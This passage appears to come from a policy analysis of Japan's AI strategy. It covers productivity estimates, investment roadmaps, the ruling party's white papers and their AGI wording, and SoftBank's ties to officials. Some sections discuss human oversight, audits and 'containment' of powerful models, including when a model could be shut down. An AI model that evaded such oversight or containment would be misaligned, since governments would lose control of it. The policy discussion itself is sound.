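If AI adds 0.2 percentage points to Japan's growth in each of the 14 years from 2026, output in 2040 will be about 2.8% higher than it would otherwise have been (1.002¹⁴ ≈ 1.028). This assumes that the effect lasts four years longer than the official table covers. Companies would probably also invest more as productivity rose, which in standard growth models would bring the total gain to about 4%.

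A gain of 2.8% would still be worth about ¥30 trillion a year in the government's best case for 2040, an economy of ¥1,100 trillion. But the official population projection implies that the working-age population will shrink by about 1% a year on average until 2070. An extra 0.2 percentage points of productivity growth would offset only a fifth to a third of the resulting loss of output, depending on the share of production attributed to labour.

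The economist Masayuki Morikawa reviews several other estimates in the column *人工知能の生産性効果* (2025) and finds nothing close to a consensus. Daron Acemoglu puts the gain for the United States below 0.1 percentage points a year, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel give a range from 0.1 to 1.2. The Daiwa Institute of Research's *AI活用で日本経済はどう変わるのか？* (Tamura et al., 2026) estimates 0.5 points for generative AI in Japan, 0.9 with physical AI, and 1.5 if adoption speeds up further. The government's slides give 1.3% a year for AI, robots and self-driving vehicles together.

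| Assumption | Extra growth per year | Extra output if it lasted 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate for the United States | Below 0.1 points | Below 1.4% |
| Faster adoption, in the second plan | 0.2 points | 2.8% |
| Generative AI in Japan | 0.5 points | 7% |
| Generative and physical AI in Japan | 0.9 points | 13% |
| AI, robots and self-driving vehicles, in the July slides | 1.3 points | 20% |
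| Generative and physical AI in Japan, with faster adoption | 1.5 points | 23% |

The official figures of 0.2 points and 1.3% measure different things. The first is only the extra effect on TFP of adopting AI faster. The second covers everything that AI and robots add to output per worker, including the effect of buying the machines. A speech that quotes 12 million workers and a budget paper that quotes 0.2 points can therefore both be accurate, though they give very different impressions of how much AI will do for Japan.

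### Investment to 2040

The English version of the second plan garbles its investment figures. It appears to say that investment in semiconductors will reach ¥23.1 trillion, ¥10.5 trillion and ¥68.0 trillion. In the Japanese version, ¥23.1 trillion is for vertical AI, ¥10.5 trillion is for physical AI, especially robots, and ¥68.0 trillion is for the chips at the core of "physical intelligent systems". The Cabinet Office (内閣府) draft investment roadmap, *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案）* (2026), confirms this reading by listing the three as separate items.

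Together they come to ¥101.6 trillion, two-thirds of it for chips. They are part of a larger programme for 17 strategic fields, in which the government expects public and private investment to exceed ¥370 trillion by fiscal 2040, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 370 T. Yen in Strategic Investments by FY 2040*. The 内閣府's *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案） 参考資料* explains that ministries mostly asked leading companies and industry groups about their investment plans and added up the answers over 15 years. The figures are not budget commitments, and the official total therefore already includes the companies' own expectations of AI.

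The sums are small next to SoftBank Group's investments. Yokoyama and Nohara's *Japan unveils US$2.3 tril investment plan for next 14 years* converts the ¥370 trillion at about ¥161 to the dollar. At that rate, the $64.6 billion SoftBank had put into OpenAI by October 2026 is worth about ¥10.4 trillion, almost exactly what officials expect all public and private investors to spend on physical AI in Japan over 15 years.

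The government's growth projections show no sign of superintelligence either. In the best of the Cabinet Office's three scenarios, TFP growth rises to 1.4% a year in the late 2030s. *骨太方針のポイント①* (Kanda and Akimoto, 2026), also from the Daiwa Institute, points out that this would be faster than in the United States, and that earlier governments' growth strategies did not achieve enough. *経済財政諮問会議（2026年7月30日）解説* (永濱, 2026) reports that the economy's potential growth rate reaches between 1.5% and 2% in that scenario, and falls to between zero and 0.5% if current trends continue. Even in the best scenario, Japan grows about as fast as a healthy rich country does today, whereas Son has forecast that ASI alone might take over at least 5% of the world economy.

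### Takaichi's speech of 10 July 2026

When the headquarters approved the second plan, Takaichi said that high-performance AI was directly linked to solving Japan's problems and strengthening the nation, according to the text published by the Government of Japan. She promised public and private investment in vertical AI for industrial competitiveness, including robotics, for relieving labour shortages through more efficient work, and for strategic fields such as defence and cybersecurity.

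In December, her list of problems for AI to solve had started with labour shortages, followed by disaster prevention. The July speech gives noticeably more space to industry and national power, though the change of order itself may mean nothing. She told Akazawa to build a domestic development platform for physical AI and to speed up the mass production of robots. She also asked Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, to arrange for Japan to host an AI summit soon.

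The government continued to cite demography in its case for AI. According to minutes of the 日本成長戦略会議, the growth strategy council, Minoru Kiuchi, by then the minister for growth strategy, called AI transformation an accelerator that would let Japan produce more valuable goods and services even as its population fell.

### What a plan that expected ASI would say

If Son is right, ASI will arrive by about 2034, eight years after the second plan and well within its investment period. A government that believed this would need a different plan, starting with labour shortages. Offices would no longer be short of workers, since ASI could by definition do office work better than anyone. Shortages in care, construction and transport could last longer, because robots take time to build. The most ambitious production target in the government's slides is from XPENG, a Chinese carmaker that aims for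 a million humanoid robots by 2030. Even if all of them went to Japan and each replaced one worker, they would equal a twelfth of the 12 million workers in the Mizuho estimate.

Such a plan would therefore put more weight on robots, as the current one already does, and much less on office software. It would also have to explain why a young person should train for ten years in a profession that might need far fewer people by the time they finished.

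With ASI, job losses would be a larger problem than labour shortages. In the second plan, the government promises to study where AI replaces workers and where it helps them, and to pay for retraining. It also wants to create "Advanced Essential Workers", people in jobs such as care who use technology to earn more than they do now. These measures depend on there being other jobs for displaced workers. Tamura and colleagues expect generative AI to replace mainly clerical work, and physical AI to replace carrying, cleaning and packing, so robots may take some of the jobs that a former office clerk could move into. With ASI, the government would have to plan for people who cannot earn a living from work. It would also need another way to fund pensions and health insurance, which rely heavily on contributions from wages.

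The second plan says people must keep responsibility for decisions. A footnote describes three arrangements under discussion. A person can take part in each task ("human in the loop"), design and monitor the process while AI does the work ("human on the loop"), or keep the initiative and use AI as a tool ("human in the lead"). The plan does not choose between them. All three require a person who understands what the AI is doing well enough to object, and Son's comparison of people with goldfish implies that nobody would understand it that well.

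A government that took ASI seriously would have to decide what evidence would justify stopping a company from training or releasing a system, and who could order it to stop. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the government would also need agreements with both countries. The second plan calls for Japan to lead international discussions on the most capable models, which is a start, but it sets no capability level at which any of these steps should be taken.

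### Whether productivity is the right frame

Officials have a strong reason to build the plan on demography. Everyone who will be of working age in 2040 has already been born, so only migration and deaths can change the size of that group. No AI forecast is nearly as certain. Son moved his dates by nine years in a single revision, and SoftBank gains if people believe them. A finance ministry official could reasonably refuse to redesign the pension system around his forecasts.

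Adoption also seems useful whether or not AI keeps improving. Existing models would still save time if progress stopped, and if it continued, organisations with usable data and experienced staff could put better models to work sooner. The cabinet can revise the plan when the technology changes, and has already done so, moving agentic AI from a brief mention to the centre of the strategy in under seven months. On this view, officials don't need to know when AGI will arrive, because they would do much the same things this year regardless.

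The weakness of this argument is that it covers little besides adoption. Retraining is much less useful if people stop working. Rebuilding every organisation around AI makes sense if AI remains a tool, but it would leave a country badly exposed if the systems became hard to control, since by then few offices could work without them. Refusing to adopt AI would not make a foreign superintelligence any safer, as the plan's defenders can reply, but that is a reason to work on control as well as adoption.

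Annual revision does not solve this either. It works for measures that take a year, such as a subsidy or a new guideline, but evaluators take longer to recruit and train, and an international agreement can take a decade. If the government starts on these only once AGI is obvious, that year's July revision will come too late.

Officials could prepare for more than one future without endorsing Son's dates. In 2016, the communications ministry's conference recommended scenario planning for loss of control. The Cabinet Office already uses three economic scenarios to 2040, in which annual growth differs by more than a percentage point. A chapter on what the government would do if AI matched people at most work by 2030, by 2035, or not at all would take a few months of officials' time, and the demographic case for adopting AI is no reason to leave it out.

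## The ruling party's AI white papers and the arrival of the term AGI

Neither cabinet plan mentions AGI, but the ruling Liberal Democratic Party used the term four times in *AI White Paper 2.0*, a 50-page set of proposals published less than two months before the second plan. The Japanese original, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0*, is dated 19 May 2026. The party's AI subcommittee had compiled the proposals on 23 April and issued summary slides that month. The white paper gives no date for AGI's arrival and does not mention superintelligence. The party most likely took the term AGI from Google DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg had spoken to the subcommittee in March, and not from Masayoshi Son.

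### The papers before 2026

The LDP set up a project team on AI in February 2023 because it feared the government was reacting too slowly to ChatGPT, according to DIGITIMES. The same article cites the newspaper Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun's view that politicians were taking over the leadership of AI strategy from the ministries. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke to the team on 10 April, the day he met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, and the party published its first AI white paper that month.

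Masaaki Taira, who chaired the team, handed the paper to Kishida on 9 May. The Policy Research Council also approved it as party policy, according to a party news item reposted in *AI web3 White Paper*. The handover came 11 days before the G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process and almost five months before Son first gave a date for AGI, so his dated forecasts cannot explain why the party took up AI.

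The Liberal Democratic Party team published its next paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略*, on 11 April 2024, six months after those forecasts. It calls the team's first paper the "big bang" of Japanese AI. One chapter covers competitiveness and another covers safety, with headings on governance, disinformation and copyright. None of the headings mentions AGI or superintelligence. The paper also reached the communications ministry, whose website hosts it as "reference material 4-2", so officials probably circulated it at a meeting.

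Members of the party's working group had drafted a law that February, the "Responsible AI Promotion Basic Act". It would have let the government designate developers of large foundation models, require safety tests and reports from them, and punish those who did not comply. The party now describes this draft as the foundation of the AI Promotion Act, but the Act has no separate rules for these developers and no penalties.

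In 2026 the Liberal Democratic Party asked the Cabinet Office to keep considering whether companies whose AI society depends on as infrastructure should report on their safety arrangements. It also wants the office to consider penalties for companies that act in bad faith and ignore requests under Article 16.

### Four mentions in 50 pages

The 2026 paper opens with the arrival of agentic AI. The party then quotes Legg, who told the subcommittee that this was "only the beginning of an enormous transformation". The April slides repeat the quotation directly after the cover.

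In English, the party introduces Legg as the person "who coined the term AGI". The Japanese wording, 世に送り出した, is closer to "sent it out into the world", which is more accurate because the physicist Mark Gubrud had used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, several years before Legg suggested it as a book title and helped popularize it.

The term AGI appears twice more in a proposal on the Hiroshima AI Process and once in the title of Legg's talk, which the party lists in an annex. The party spells out the abbreviation but does not explain how to recognise AGI. It also gives no date for AGI, although Legg, its guest, has for more than a decade publicly given about even odds of AGI by 2028. That year is within the range of 2027 to 2029 that Son gave in June 2024.

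The party comes closest to giving a date in its section on robots. It wants the economy ministry to develop a foundation model for physical AI, under a project budgeted at ¥387.3 billion for fiscal 2026. By 2027 the underlying agent technology should match the top models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests of AI. By 2029 the systems should be able to do real-world tasks, including specialised professional work.

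A machine that did all professional work would be close to AGI, but one that did only some of it would meet the target. The 2027 goal is also hard to plan for, because nobody knew in 2026 how good the top models of 2027 would be. These are aims for a funded project and do not show that the party expects AGI by 2029.

In the Japanese text, the party writes 汎用人工知能 once, to explain the abbreviation AGI. It uses 汎用AI to mean general-purpose tools, in a heading where it urges Japan to do more than just use them. In the section on science, it mentions AI that surpasses people in "certain fields", which falls well short of AGI.

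### Audits and containment

Under the heading that mentions "the AGI era", the party asks the communications ministry to keep leading talks on the Hiroshima AI Process within the G7 and with other partners. It says that as technology accelerates "toward AGI", the ministry should also lead talks on auditing particularly powerful models that could threaten society, and on containing them if they do.

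The two versions differ slightly on the audits. Countries would discuss "the timing of appropriate auditing" in the English version and audits at the appropriate time (適切なタイミングでの監査) in the Japanese. The Japanese wording leaves more room to settle what an audit should involve. The party does not say in either version when the right time would be.

Before training, auditors could examine only a developer's plans and safeguards. Before release, they could test the model itself, although the developer's staff might already have been using it for months. After release, they would have evidence from real use, but any harm might already have happened.

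Containment depends on how a company distributes its model. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can shut it down or cut its network access, much as the communications ministry's experts proposed in 2016. Once the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can keep and run a copy. Governments would therefore have to act before publication or rely on defences against whatever the model could do.

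The Hiroshima code of conduct already calls for developers to combine their own tests with independent outside testing. The party mainly adds that governments should discuss containment before they need it. But it proposes only talks, and China, whose companies publish many capable models, is not in the G7. Containment would work reliably only if partners outside the group included China.

### The demographic case beside AGI

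One page after the Legg quotation, the party makes the familiar argument from population decline. It says Japan will benefit more than any other country from automation, greater efficiency and remote operation, because its ageing, labour shortages and worn-out infrastructure are so severe. It wants Japan, as the first country to face such problems, to become the first to solve them.

The party gives no comparison with other countries to support "greatest in the world". South Korea, for example, has a much lower birth rate than Japan. A need for automation also does not ensure that people will adopt it. By the party's own figures, fewer than 10% of Japanese companies with under 100 employees use AI, and Japan ranks 54th out of 55 countries in an OECD comparison of AI use in schools.

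AGI would also disrupt the party's plans for work. The party expects people to concentrate on supervision, decisions and emotional understanding and to leave everything else to AI, but an AGI could, by definition, do most of those tasks too.

The party has a partial answer, because its definition of "what only humans can do" includes responsibilities people ought to keep as well as tasks machines cannot perform. A doctor could remain answerable for a diagnosis even if a machine made better ones. This would preserve the doctor's authority, but not necessarily many jobs.

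The party proposes retraining, a stronger safety net and better matching at public employment offices for workers whose jobs disappear. It cites an OECD estimate that 27% of occupations are at risk of automation, and research suggesting that agentic AI will hurt inexperienced young workers more than older ones. It wants to move people into occupations that AI cannot easily replace, such as essential services, although elsewhere in the paper it asks ministries to promote robots for care, logistics and construction.

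The party recognizes that more general models could upset its industrial strategy. In its section on vertical AI, it warns that general-purpose foundation models may eventually replace models built for one industry, and concludes that Japan must develop vertical AI quickly. But if general models took over soon, Japan would lose its investment in vertical AI even if it had moved quickly, except for the data and workplace knowledge that companies could reuse with a general model.

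### Who spoke to the party

The LDP lists 26 meetings on AI and related subjects between 23 October 2025 and 23 April 2026. National ministries or agencies presented at 15 of them, more than any company did.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke on 29 October 2025. His agenda covered Anthropic's origins and its vision for responsible AI, as well as its products, sales plans and partnerships in Japan. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI and wrote in 2024 that it could arrive as early as 2026. The party later used Anthropic's reports on cyberattacks and on its Mythos model as the main evidence that AI had become a new kind of security threat.

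Legg spoke with Shane Gu, a research manager at Google DeepMind, on 17 March 2026 under the title "Arrival of the AGI era and Japan's possibilities". The Japanese term for "AGI era", AGI時代, also appears in the heading of the Hiroshima proposal. The communications ministry, which would lead the talks, appears in the list only once, at a meeting on data centres.

Legg's talk is the best-documented source for the party's AGI wording, because the party quotes him by name, uses the same phrase and compiled its proposals five weeks after hearing him. Legg and Gu may not have chosen the talk's title, and someone in the party may already have wanted to discuss AGI. Even so, the party went to Google DeepMind rather than Son for an authority on the subject.

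Neither SoftBank company appears in the list, although the subcommittee discussed subjects on which both have a lot to say. NTT, SoftBank Corp.'s larger rival, was the company that presented at the meeting on Japanese language models, and its data centre business spoke at the meeting on data centres. OpenAI, in which SoftBank Group has invested heavily, is also missing. The working group's seven members are a former senior digital official, two academics or think-tank researchers, three lawyers at large firms and the head of an AI company, AVILEN.

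The one indirect link to SoftBank Group is Yutaka Matsuo, who joined its board in 2019. He spoke about national AI strategy on 25 February 2026, but the party lists him as a University of Tokyo professor.

Son could have discussed AGI with senior LDP members at any time since 2023 without appearing in the annex. The annex lists the people who gave presentations, not everyone who attended, and it leaves out private meetings, telephone calls and the work of other party bodies. It also begins in October 2025, so it does not show who spoke to the teams that wrote the earlier papers.

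A company's appearance at a party meeting does not prove that it has influence. TikTok attended one meeting to report on Seedance 2.0, a video generator, and the Cabinet Office also spoke there. Visa's president discussed payments. A company may appear because members want its advice, because it wants customers or because the party wants an explanation.

### From the party's paper to the cabinet's plan

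In July 2026, the government adopted much of what the party wanted, either in the second AI Basic Plan or in Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's speech on it.

| Subject | Party proposal, May 2026 | Government position, July 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on foreign AI | Open "AI Sovereignty" | Open "AI Sovereignty" | Same goal |
| Industrial priorities | Physical and vertical AI | Physical and vertical AI | Same priorities |
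| Reorganisation | Redesign society on the premise of AI | Every organisation should review its work on the premise of AI | Very similar wording |
| AI Safety Institute | More staff, with Britain as the benchmark | More technical staff, no number in the plan | Adopted without a firm target |
| Companies that ignore requests | Consider penalties | Review the AI Promotion Act | No promise of penalties |
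| AI summit in Japan | Fiscal 2028 | Arrange to host one soon | Adopted in principle |
| Most powerful models | Talks on audits and containment for "the AGI era" | Talks on the most capable models | Adopted without "AGI" |

Officials must have written much of the government's plan in parallel with the party's paper, so the similarities do not mean that the cabinet copied the party. The government had an English draft of its plan by 19 June, only 31 days after the date on the party's paper. "AI transformation", the term behind the reorganisation proposals, had already appeared in a footnote to the first plan in December.

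The list of meetings shows that the government also passed ideas to the party. The Cabinet Office presented an outline of the first plan to LDP members on 23 October and a draft on 10 December, nine days before the AI Strategic Headquarters approved it. On 22 April 2026, the day before the subcommittee compiled its paper, three government bodies briefed members on the AI, digital and cybersecurity parts of the national growth strategy.

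The party had already used "strategic indispensability" in a December 2020 proposal on economic security, alongside "strategic autonomy", and both terms later spread through government policy. The party seems to have used the phrase before the government did, but neither AGI nor Son had anything to do with it.

"AI Sovereignty" is the most likely example of a more recent contribution from the party, which gave it a whole chapter two months before the second plan made it a goal. Even here, the Cabinet Office may have been working on the idea first.

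The LDP asked the government for about ¥1 trillion over five years for AI in scientific research. That is roughly ¥200 billion a year, about half the 2026 budget of the physical AI project. The headline of Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years* exaggerates the request, because it suggests that the party itself would spend the money, and on AI in general.

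The proposal on powerful models changed most between the two texts. The plan keeps the idea of international talks but has no clear counterpart to containment. It partly covers the party's request for audits by having the AI Safety Institute evaluate the most capable models for threats to national security.

The draft plan that went to the headquarters on 10 July did not contain the term "AGI", and no published earlier version shows that it ever did, so it would be wrong to conclude that officials deleted it. They may instead have written their own passage on powerful models.

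The government had reasons to avoid the term AGI in cabinet decisions. These decisions bind every ministry, and Japanese law has no definition of AGI for the ministries to apply. The government's advisers also disagreed about how close AGI was. In April 2026, a month after Legg spoke to the party about the arrival of the AGI era, a Cabinet Office paper recorded one adviser's opinion that nothing like AGI was coming soon.

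The plan's term, "highly capable frontier AI", avoids that dispute because an evaluator can test the best model available without deciding whether it is AGI. But officials can also follow the plan for years without discussing what they would do if a model matched people at nearly every intellectual task, a question the party at least raised with a ministry through its wording.

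## SoftBank's contacts with government: meetings, advisers and public money

SoftBank has had good access to the Japanese government since 2023. Masayoshi Son has visited a prime minister, a director of SoftBank Group chairs the government's main panel of AI experts, and the economy ministry has subsidised SoftBank Corp.'s computing. Son's forecasts could have reached officials by any of these routes, but officials' published accounts of the contacts are about business, productivity and dependence on foreign technology.

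### Son, Altman and Ishiba, February 2025

On 3 February 2025 Son told an audience of Japanese executives that AGI would come sooner than he had recently thought. Later that day he and Sam Altman of OpenAI met Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba. Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan PM to meet execs of OpenAI, SoftBank Group* reported that the prime minister's office had announced that Altman's co-founder Greg Brockman would also attend. The official account, the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Meeting with Mr. SON Masayoshi and Mr. Sam Altman* (2025), is a single sentence that names only Son and Altman and does not say what the meeting was about.

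According to a Kyodo report in Japan Today, Son came to tell Ishiba about SB OpenAI Japan, the joint venture he had just announced. Ishiba promised measures to "strengthen collaboration between Japan and the United States on artificial intelligence". Altman told reporters afterwards that the venture would help bring "very advanced AI to the Japanese market". The report includes no quotes about AGI or superintelligence.

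Ishiba had other reasons to talk about working with the United States. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a chatbot that drew worldwide attention, which Kyodo mentions as background to the meeting. Ishiba was also about to fly to Washington for his first meeting with President Trump.

Son's business plans that day fit Ishiba's reply better than his forecast does. SoftBank (2025) and Kyodo reported that OpenAI and the SoftBank companies would each own half of the venture, which would sell Japanese companies an AI system called "Cristal intelligence". SoftBank would be the first customer, paying about $3 billion a year, and would send about 1,000 employees to help launch the service. Son wanted to expand later into government, medicine and education, so the state was a possible customer. He also said the venture would manage clients' information inside Japan, which addresses a concern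 officials often raise about foreign AI.

Ishiba met Trump on 7 February. In the Trump administration's *Joint Statement by President Trump and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba of Japan* (2025), the two leaders announced a "new golden age" in relations between their countries. They grouped AI with quantum computing and advanced chips as technologies in which they wanted to lead the world. This is consistent with what Ishiba had told Son and Altman, but allied governments usually write about AI this way. The statement uses neither of Son's terms and gives no date.

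### Kishida, Takaichi and the other callers

Altman, who came in April 2023, was the important early visitor on AI under Fumio Kishida. Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired Kishida's AI Strategy Council, included a chronology of Japan's AI policy in his slides *生成AIの産業における可能性* (2024). For the period between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the founding of Japan's AI Safety Institute in February 2024, it lists Altman's visit, seven releases of AI models by American companies and the attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI. It includes neither a meeting with Son nor his October 2023 speech, although Matsuo was on the board of Son's company at the time.

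Other American executives have had similar access. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta discussed AI with Kishida in February 2024. Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Sanae Takaichi on 29 October 2025, eight days after she became prime minister. The official notice of that meeting, *Courtesy Call from Anthropic CEO Amodei* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025), is as short as the one for Son and also leaves out what the two discussed. The office evidently writes such notices this way routinely, so the omission in Son's notice does not show whether he talked to Ishiba about superintelligence.

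They can also leave out who was there. On 3 April 2026 a photographer for AFP took a picture of Takaichi before a meeting at her office. The caption, published by Channels TV (2026), names five people with her:

- Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft
- Miki Tsusaka, the president of Microsoft Japan
- Junichi Miyakawa, the chief executive of SoftBank Corp.
- Kunihiro Tanaka, the chief executive of the data centre company Sakura Internet
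- Toshiro Ino, a vice-minister at the economy ministry

The Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2026) recorded the same occasion as a courtesy call by Smith "and others", so anyone searching the official notices for SoftBank would miss it.

The guest list suggests that the meeting was more likely about data centres than superintelligence. Microsoft sells AI services that need data centres, and SoftBank Corp. and Sakura Internet both run them. Like Son, Miyakawa could still have told Takaichi about superintelligence, because the two men have made much the same forecasts.

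Takaichi had already worked on AI policy in earlier ministerial posts. As communications minister in 2016, she presented the controllability principle to the G7. In 2023 she was the minister for science and technology policy, and the Cabinet Office's member list for the AI Strategy Council includes her among the government participants.

### Yutaka Matsuo's two roles

Matsuo is the most direct personal link between SoftBank Group and official AI policy. Records from both SoftBank and the government confirm that he held a role with each at the same time.

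| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | Joins the board of SoftBank Group as an outside director |
| May 2023 | Chairs the AI Strategy Council |
| 2024 | Also chairs the AI Institutional Study Group, which prepared the ground for the AI Promotion Act |
| 2025 | Chairs the Expert Panel on AI Strategy and joins the government's growth strategy council |
| 9 April 2026 | Still chairs the Expert Panel |
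| 24 June 2026 | Still an outside director of SoftBank Group |

The dates of Matsuo's government posts come mainly from the University of Tokyo's *Yutaka Matsuo*, and the Government of Japan's minutes of the April 2026 meeting list him as chair. SoftBank Group's *Personnel Change and Formation of Board Directors* (2026) confirms he was still on the board that June. He has therefore held both roles for more than three years, during which the government wrote its AI law and both national plans.

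SoftBank knew about his government work when it chose him. SoftBank Group's *Biography* (2024) cites his expertise in AI and his service on "Government-led working groups", and says he advises the board on long-term strategy. It also classes him as an "independent officer", which under the Tokyo Stock Exchange's rules means he is unlikely to have a conflict of interest with ordinary shareholders. The label does not mean he is independent of SoftBank's interests when he advises the government.

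The Government of Japan's member list for the Expert Panel gives only Matsuo's university title. Seven of the 16 members are listed with their companies, so a reader could take Matsuo for an academic with no stake in the industry. The government probably just listed everyone's main job. Matsuo disclosed his directorship to the communications ministry in a 2025 presentation, *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開*, which shows it on the same slide as his two government chairs.

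His ties to the industry also extend beyond SoftBank, so any commercial motive behind his advice need not involve SoftBank. In June 2024 Google, a competitor of OpenAI, became a partner of his laboratory in a project to apply generative AI to local problems in all 47 prefectures. His laboratory had produced 35 start-ups by April 2025, and he became an outside director of Panasonic Holdings that year.

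### What Matsuo says about AGI

Six months after Son first gave a date for AGI, the moderator of a round table asked Matsuo what the singularity would mean for humanity and for Japan. Matsuo thought the discussion would wander if it started there, and preferred to talk about using existing generative AI to make industry more productive. The magazine Japan Spotlight published the exchange in *AIは、人間の敵か味方か？* (2024). Matsuo was sure that AI would spread through society over the next five, ten or twenty years and expected several more large breakthroughs, but he did not say whether any of them would be AGI.

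The other two guests answered the same question. Akiko Murakami, the head of the AI Safety Institute, spoke first from a business point of view. She accepted that the singularity would become a risk, then said that AI would have to take on more than simple tasks as the workforce shrank. Chizuru Suga, who ran the economy ministry's information economy division, compared AI to the printing press. She said that people meet disruptive technologies with great fear or extravagant dreams, and that the first job was to bring AI into everyday work.

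Of the three answers, Suga's is the closest to official language, because she was there to explain the ministry's policy. Nobody mentioned Son, but his forecasts are a good example of what she advised people to set aside.

In April 2025 Matsuo gave the communications ministry a similar outlook. He expected AI agents to automate much mental work and robots to automate much physical work, but did not say when either would match people. He also made the demographic argument that Japan is ageing and cannot delay, while other countries worry about unemployment.

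Matsuo wrote differently for SoftBank's investors three months later. In *Driving Toward ASI with a Bold Balance of Offense and Defense*, Matsuo (2025) described the company's AI investments as part of "that quest to realize ASI". He wrote that Son regularly shares his strategic ambitions with the outside directors, and called them "compelling and inspiring". He still gave no date and did not define ASI. He also saw it as his job to balance Son's ambition with careful scrutiny on behalf of shareholders.

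In the same message he praised the new AI law. He thought it was right to treat risk management as a way to encourage innovation, because clear rules on privacy, security and transparency let people adopt AI with confidence. He did not tell investors that he had chaired both expert bodies that worked on the law.

Matsuo's directorship is stronger evidence of a channel between SoftBank and the government than Son's visit to Ishiba, because Matsuo has heard Son's case many times and chairs the panel that advises on the national AI plan. But his published advice to officials has been about productivity, agents, robots and start-ups, and he has used the word ASI only with shareholders. He may have passed on more in private, but if so, it did not get into the law or either plan. He was already sceptical about runaway self-improvement in 2015, four years before he joined the board.

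A director who chairs government panels can also tell Son what officials care about without revealing anything confidential. That could help explain why Son brought up ageing and the shortage of factory workers in June 2026, although anyone who follows Japanese politics could have suggested those themes.

### No SoftBank executive on the main panels

Matsuo is the only person from either SoftBank company on the government's two main AI panels. The AI Strategy Council began with eight outside members, all of whom later joined the larger Expert Panel. The Expert Panel also has members from companies including Sony, NEC, Sakura Internet and the start-ups Sakana AI and ABEJA.

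Tanaka of Sakura Internet, which competes with SoftBank Corp. to supply computing for AI, has had a seat on the council since it first met in 2023. He was therefore better placed than SoftBank's managers to influence the plan's passages on data centres. Large telecoms companies often take part in the ministries' many smaller working groups, but those groups mostly deal with subjects such as networks and technical standards.

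### Subsidies for computing

Most of the public money has gone to SoftBank Corp., which emphasizes superintelligence far less than its parent does. In July 2023, three months before Son first gave a date for AGI, the economy ministry agreed to pay about ¥5.3 billion towards a computer for training generative AI. In May 2024 the ministry approved up to ¥42.1 billion more for AI computing.

SoftBank Corp. is also building two large data centres. The first phase of the one at Tomakomai, on the northern island of Hokkaido, was to cost about ¥65 billion, and the ministry would pay about ¥30 billion of that. The company planned to open it in fiscal 2026 and eventually expand it from 50 megawatts to more than 300. The other is in Sakai, near Osaka, where SoftBank Corp. agreed in 2025 to buy part of a former Sharp television-panel factory for about ¥100 billion. It planned to start operating there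 in 2026 with about 150 megawatts.

The three grants total at most ¥77.4 billion, less than 1% of the roughly ¥10.4 trillion that SoftBank Group had put into OpenAI by October 2026. The grants matter to SoftBank Corp.'s data centre business, but they are too small to count as a national bet on Son's forecasts.

The ministry made the two computing grants on economic security grounds. Under a 2022 law, the government can pay companies to secure supplies of essential products, and it put cloud computing on the list because Japan relied heavily on foreign providers. Sakura Internet qualified for up to ¥50.1 billion in April 2024, more than SoftBank received a month later. Its managers had not forecast superintelligence within ten years. Any Japanese company that could build enough capacity had a good case for support.

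Data centres also help with weak domestic investment, the second of the three problems in the AI Basic Plans. In slides from July 2026, the Government of Japan cites a forecast that investment in AI-related facilities such as data centres will triple from ¥0.4 trillion in 2024 to ¥1.2 trillion in 2029. An official who wanted that growth would welcome SoftBank's data centres whether or not they housed an ASI.

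### A Japanese foundation model

In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a much larger plan, under which the economy ministry would provide about ¥1 trillion over five years from fiscal 2026 to develop a Japanese foundation model. SoftBank, the AI company Preferred Networks and others would set up a new company with about 100 engineers to build the model, which would have about a trillion parameters. SoftBank planned to spend ¥2 trillion of its own over six years on data centres for the work, including those at Tomakomai and Sakai.

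The ¥1 trillion is the whole project's budget over five years, so SoftBank's share would be smaller. It is separate from the ¥1 trillion the Liberal Democratic Party later requested for AI in scientific research. The first year's money was part of the ¥387.3 billion the government budgeted for domestic models and physical AI in fiscal 2026. Takaichi's July call for a domestic development platform (国産の開発基盤), published by the Government of Japan, shows that the policy was still in place.

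Officials justified the project by the need to depend less on American and Chinese models and by Japan's strength in robots and factory data. They did not cite superintelligence, and the budget suggests that they did not have it in mind. Five years of state support would come to about a tenth of what SoftBank Group has put into OpenAI. That could pay for a model that is useful in Japanese and in Japanese factories, but not for competing to build ASI, which Son expected to take $9 trillion.

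The plan also gives SoftBank an interest in both the foreign and the domestic AI at issue in Japan's sovereignty policy. SoftBank Group owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose products it sells to Japanese companies through the joint venture, while SoftBank Corp. would help build the domestic alternative. Both businesses can succeed if Japanese customers use OpenAI's models for most tasks and the domestic model for sensitive data. But in the winner-takes-all market that Son expects, few customers would choose the domestic model unless the government required it.

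Takaichi set out the official case for physical AI most fully on 12 November 2026, when she met companies in the field. According to the Government of Japan, she told them that physical AI does not take people's jobs but relieves labour shortages, which are becoming especially severe outside the big cities. She said it would also spare workers heavy and dangerous tasks. She wants Japan to have about 10 million AI robots by 2040 and to win more than 30% of the world market, worth ¥20 trillion.

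Son also made a robot forecast for 2040, predicting in 2017 that there would be 10 billion smart robots worldwide by then. Japan's share by population would be about 120 million, or 12 times Takaichi's target. Her market figures are also smaller than his. They imply a world robot market of less than ¥67 trillion, or about $0.4 trillion, whereas Son has said that ASI could be worth $9 trillion a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because hers covers only robots, but there is no sign that officials based theirs on his.

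### Power stations and Tokyo Electric

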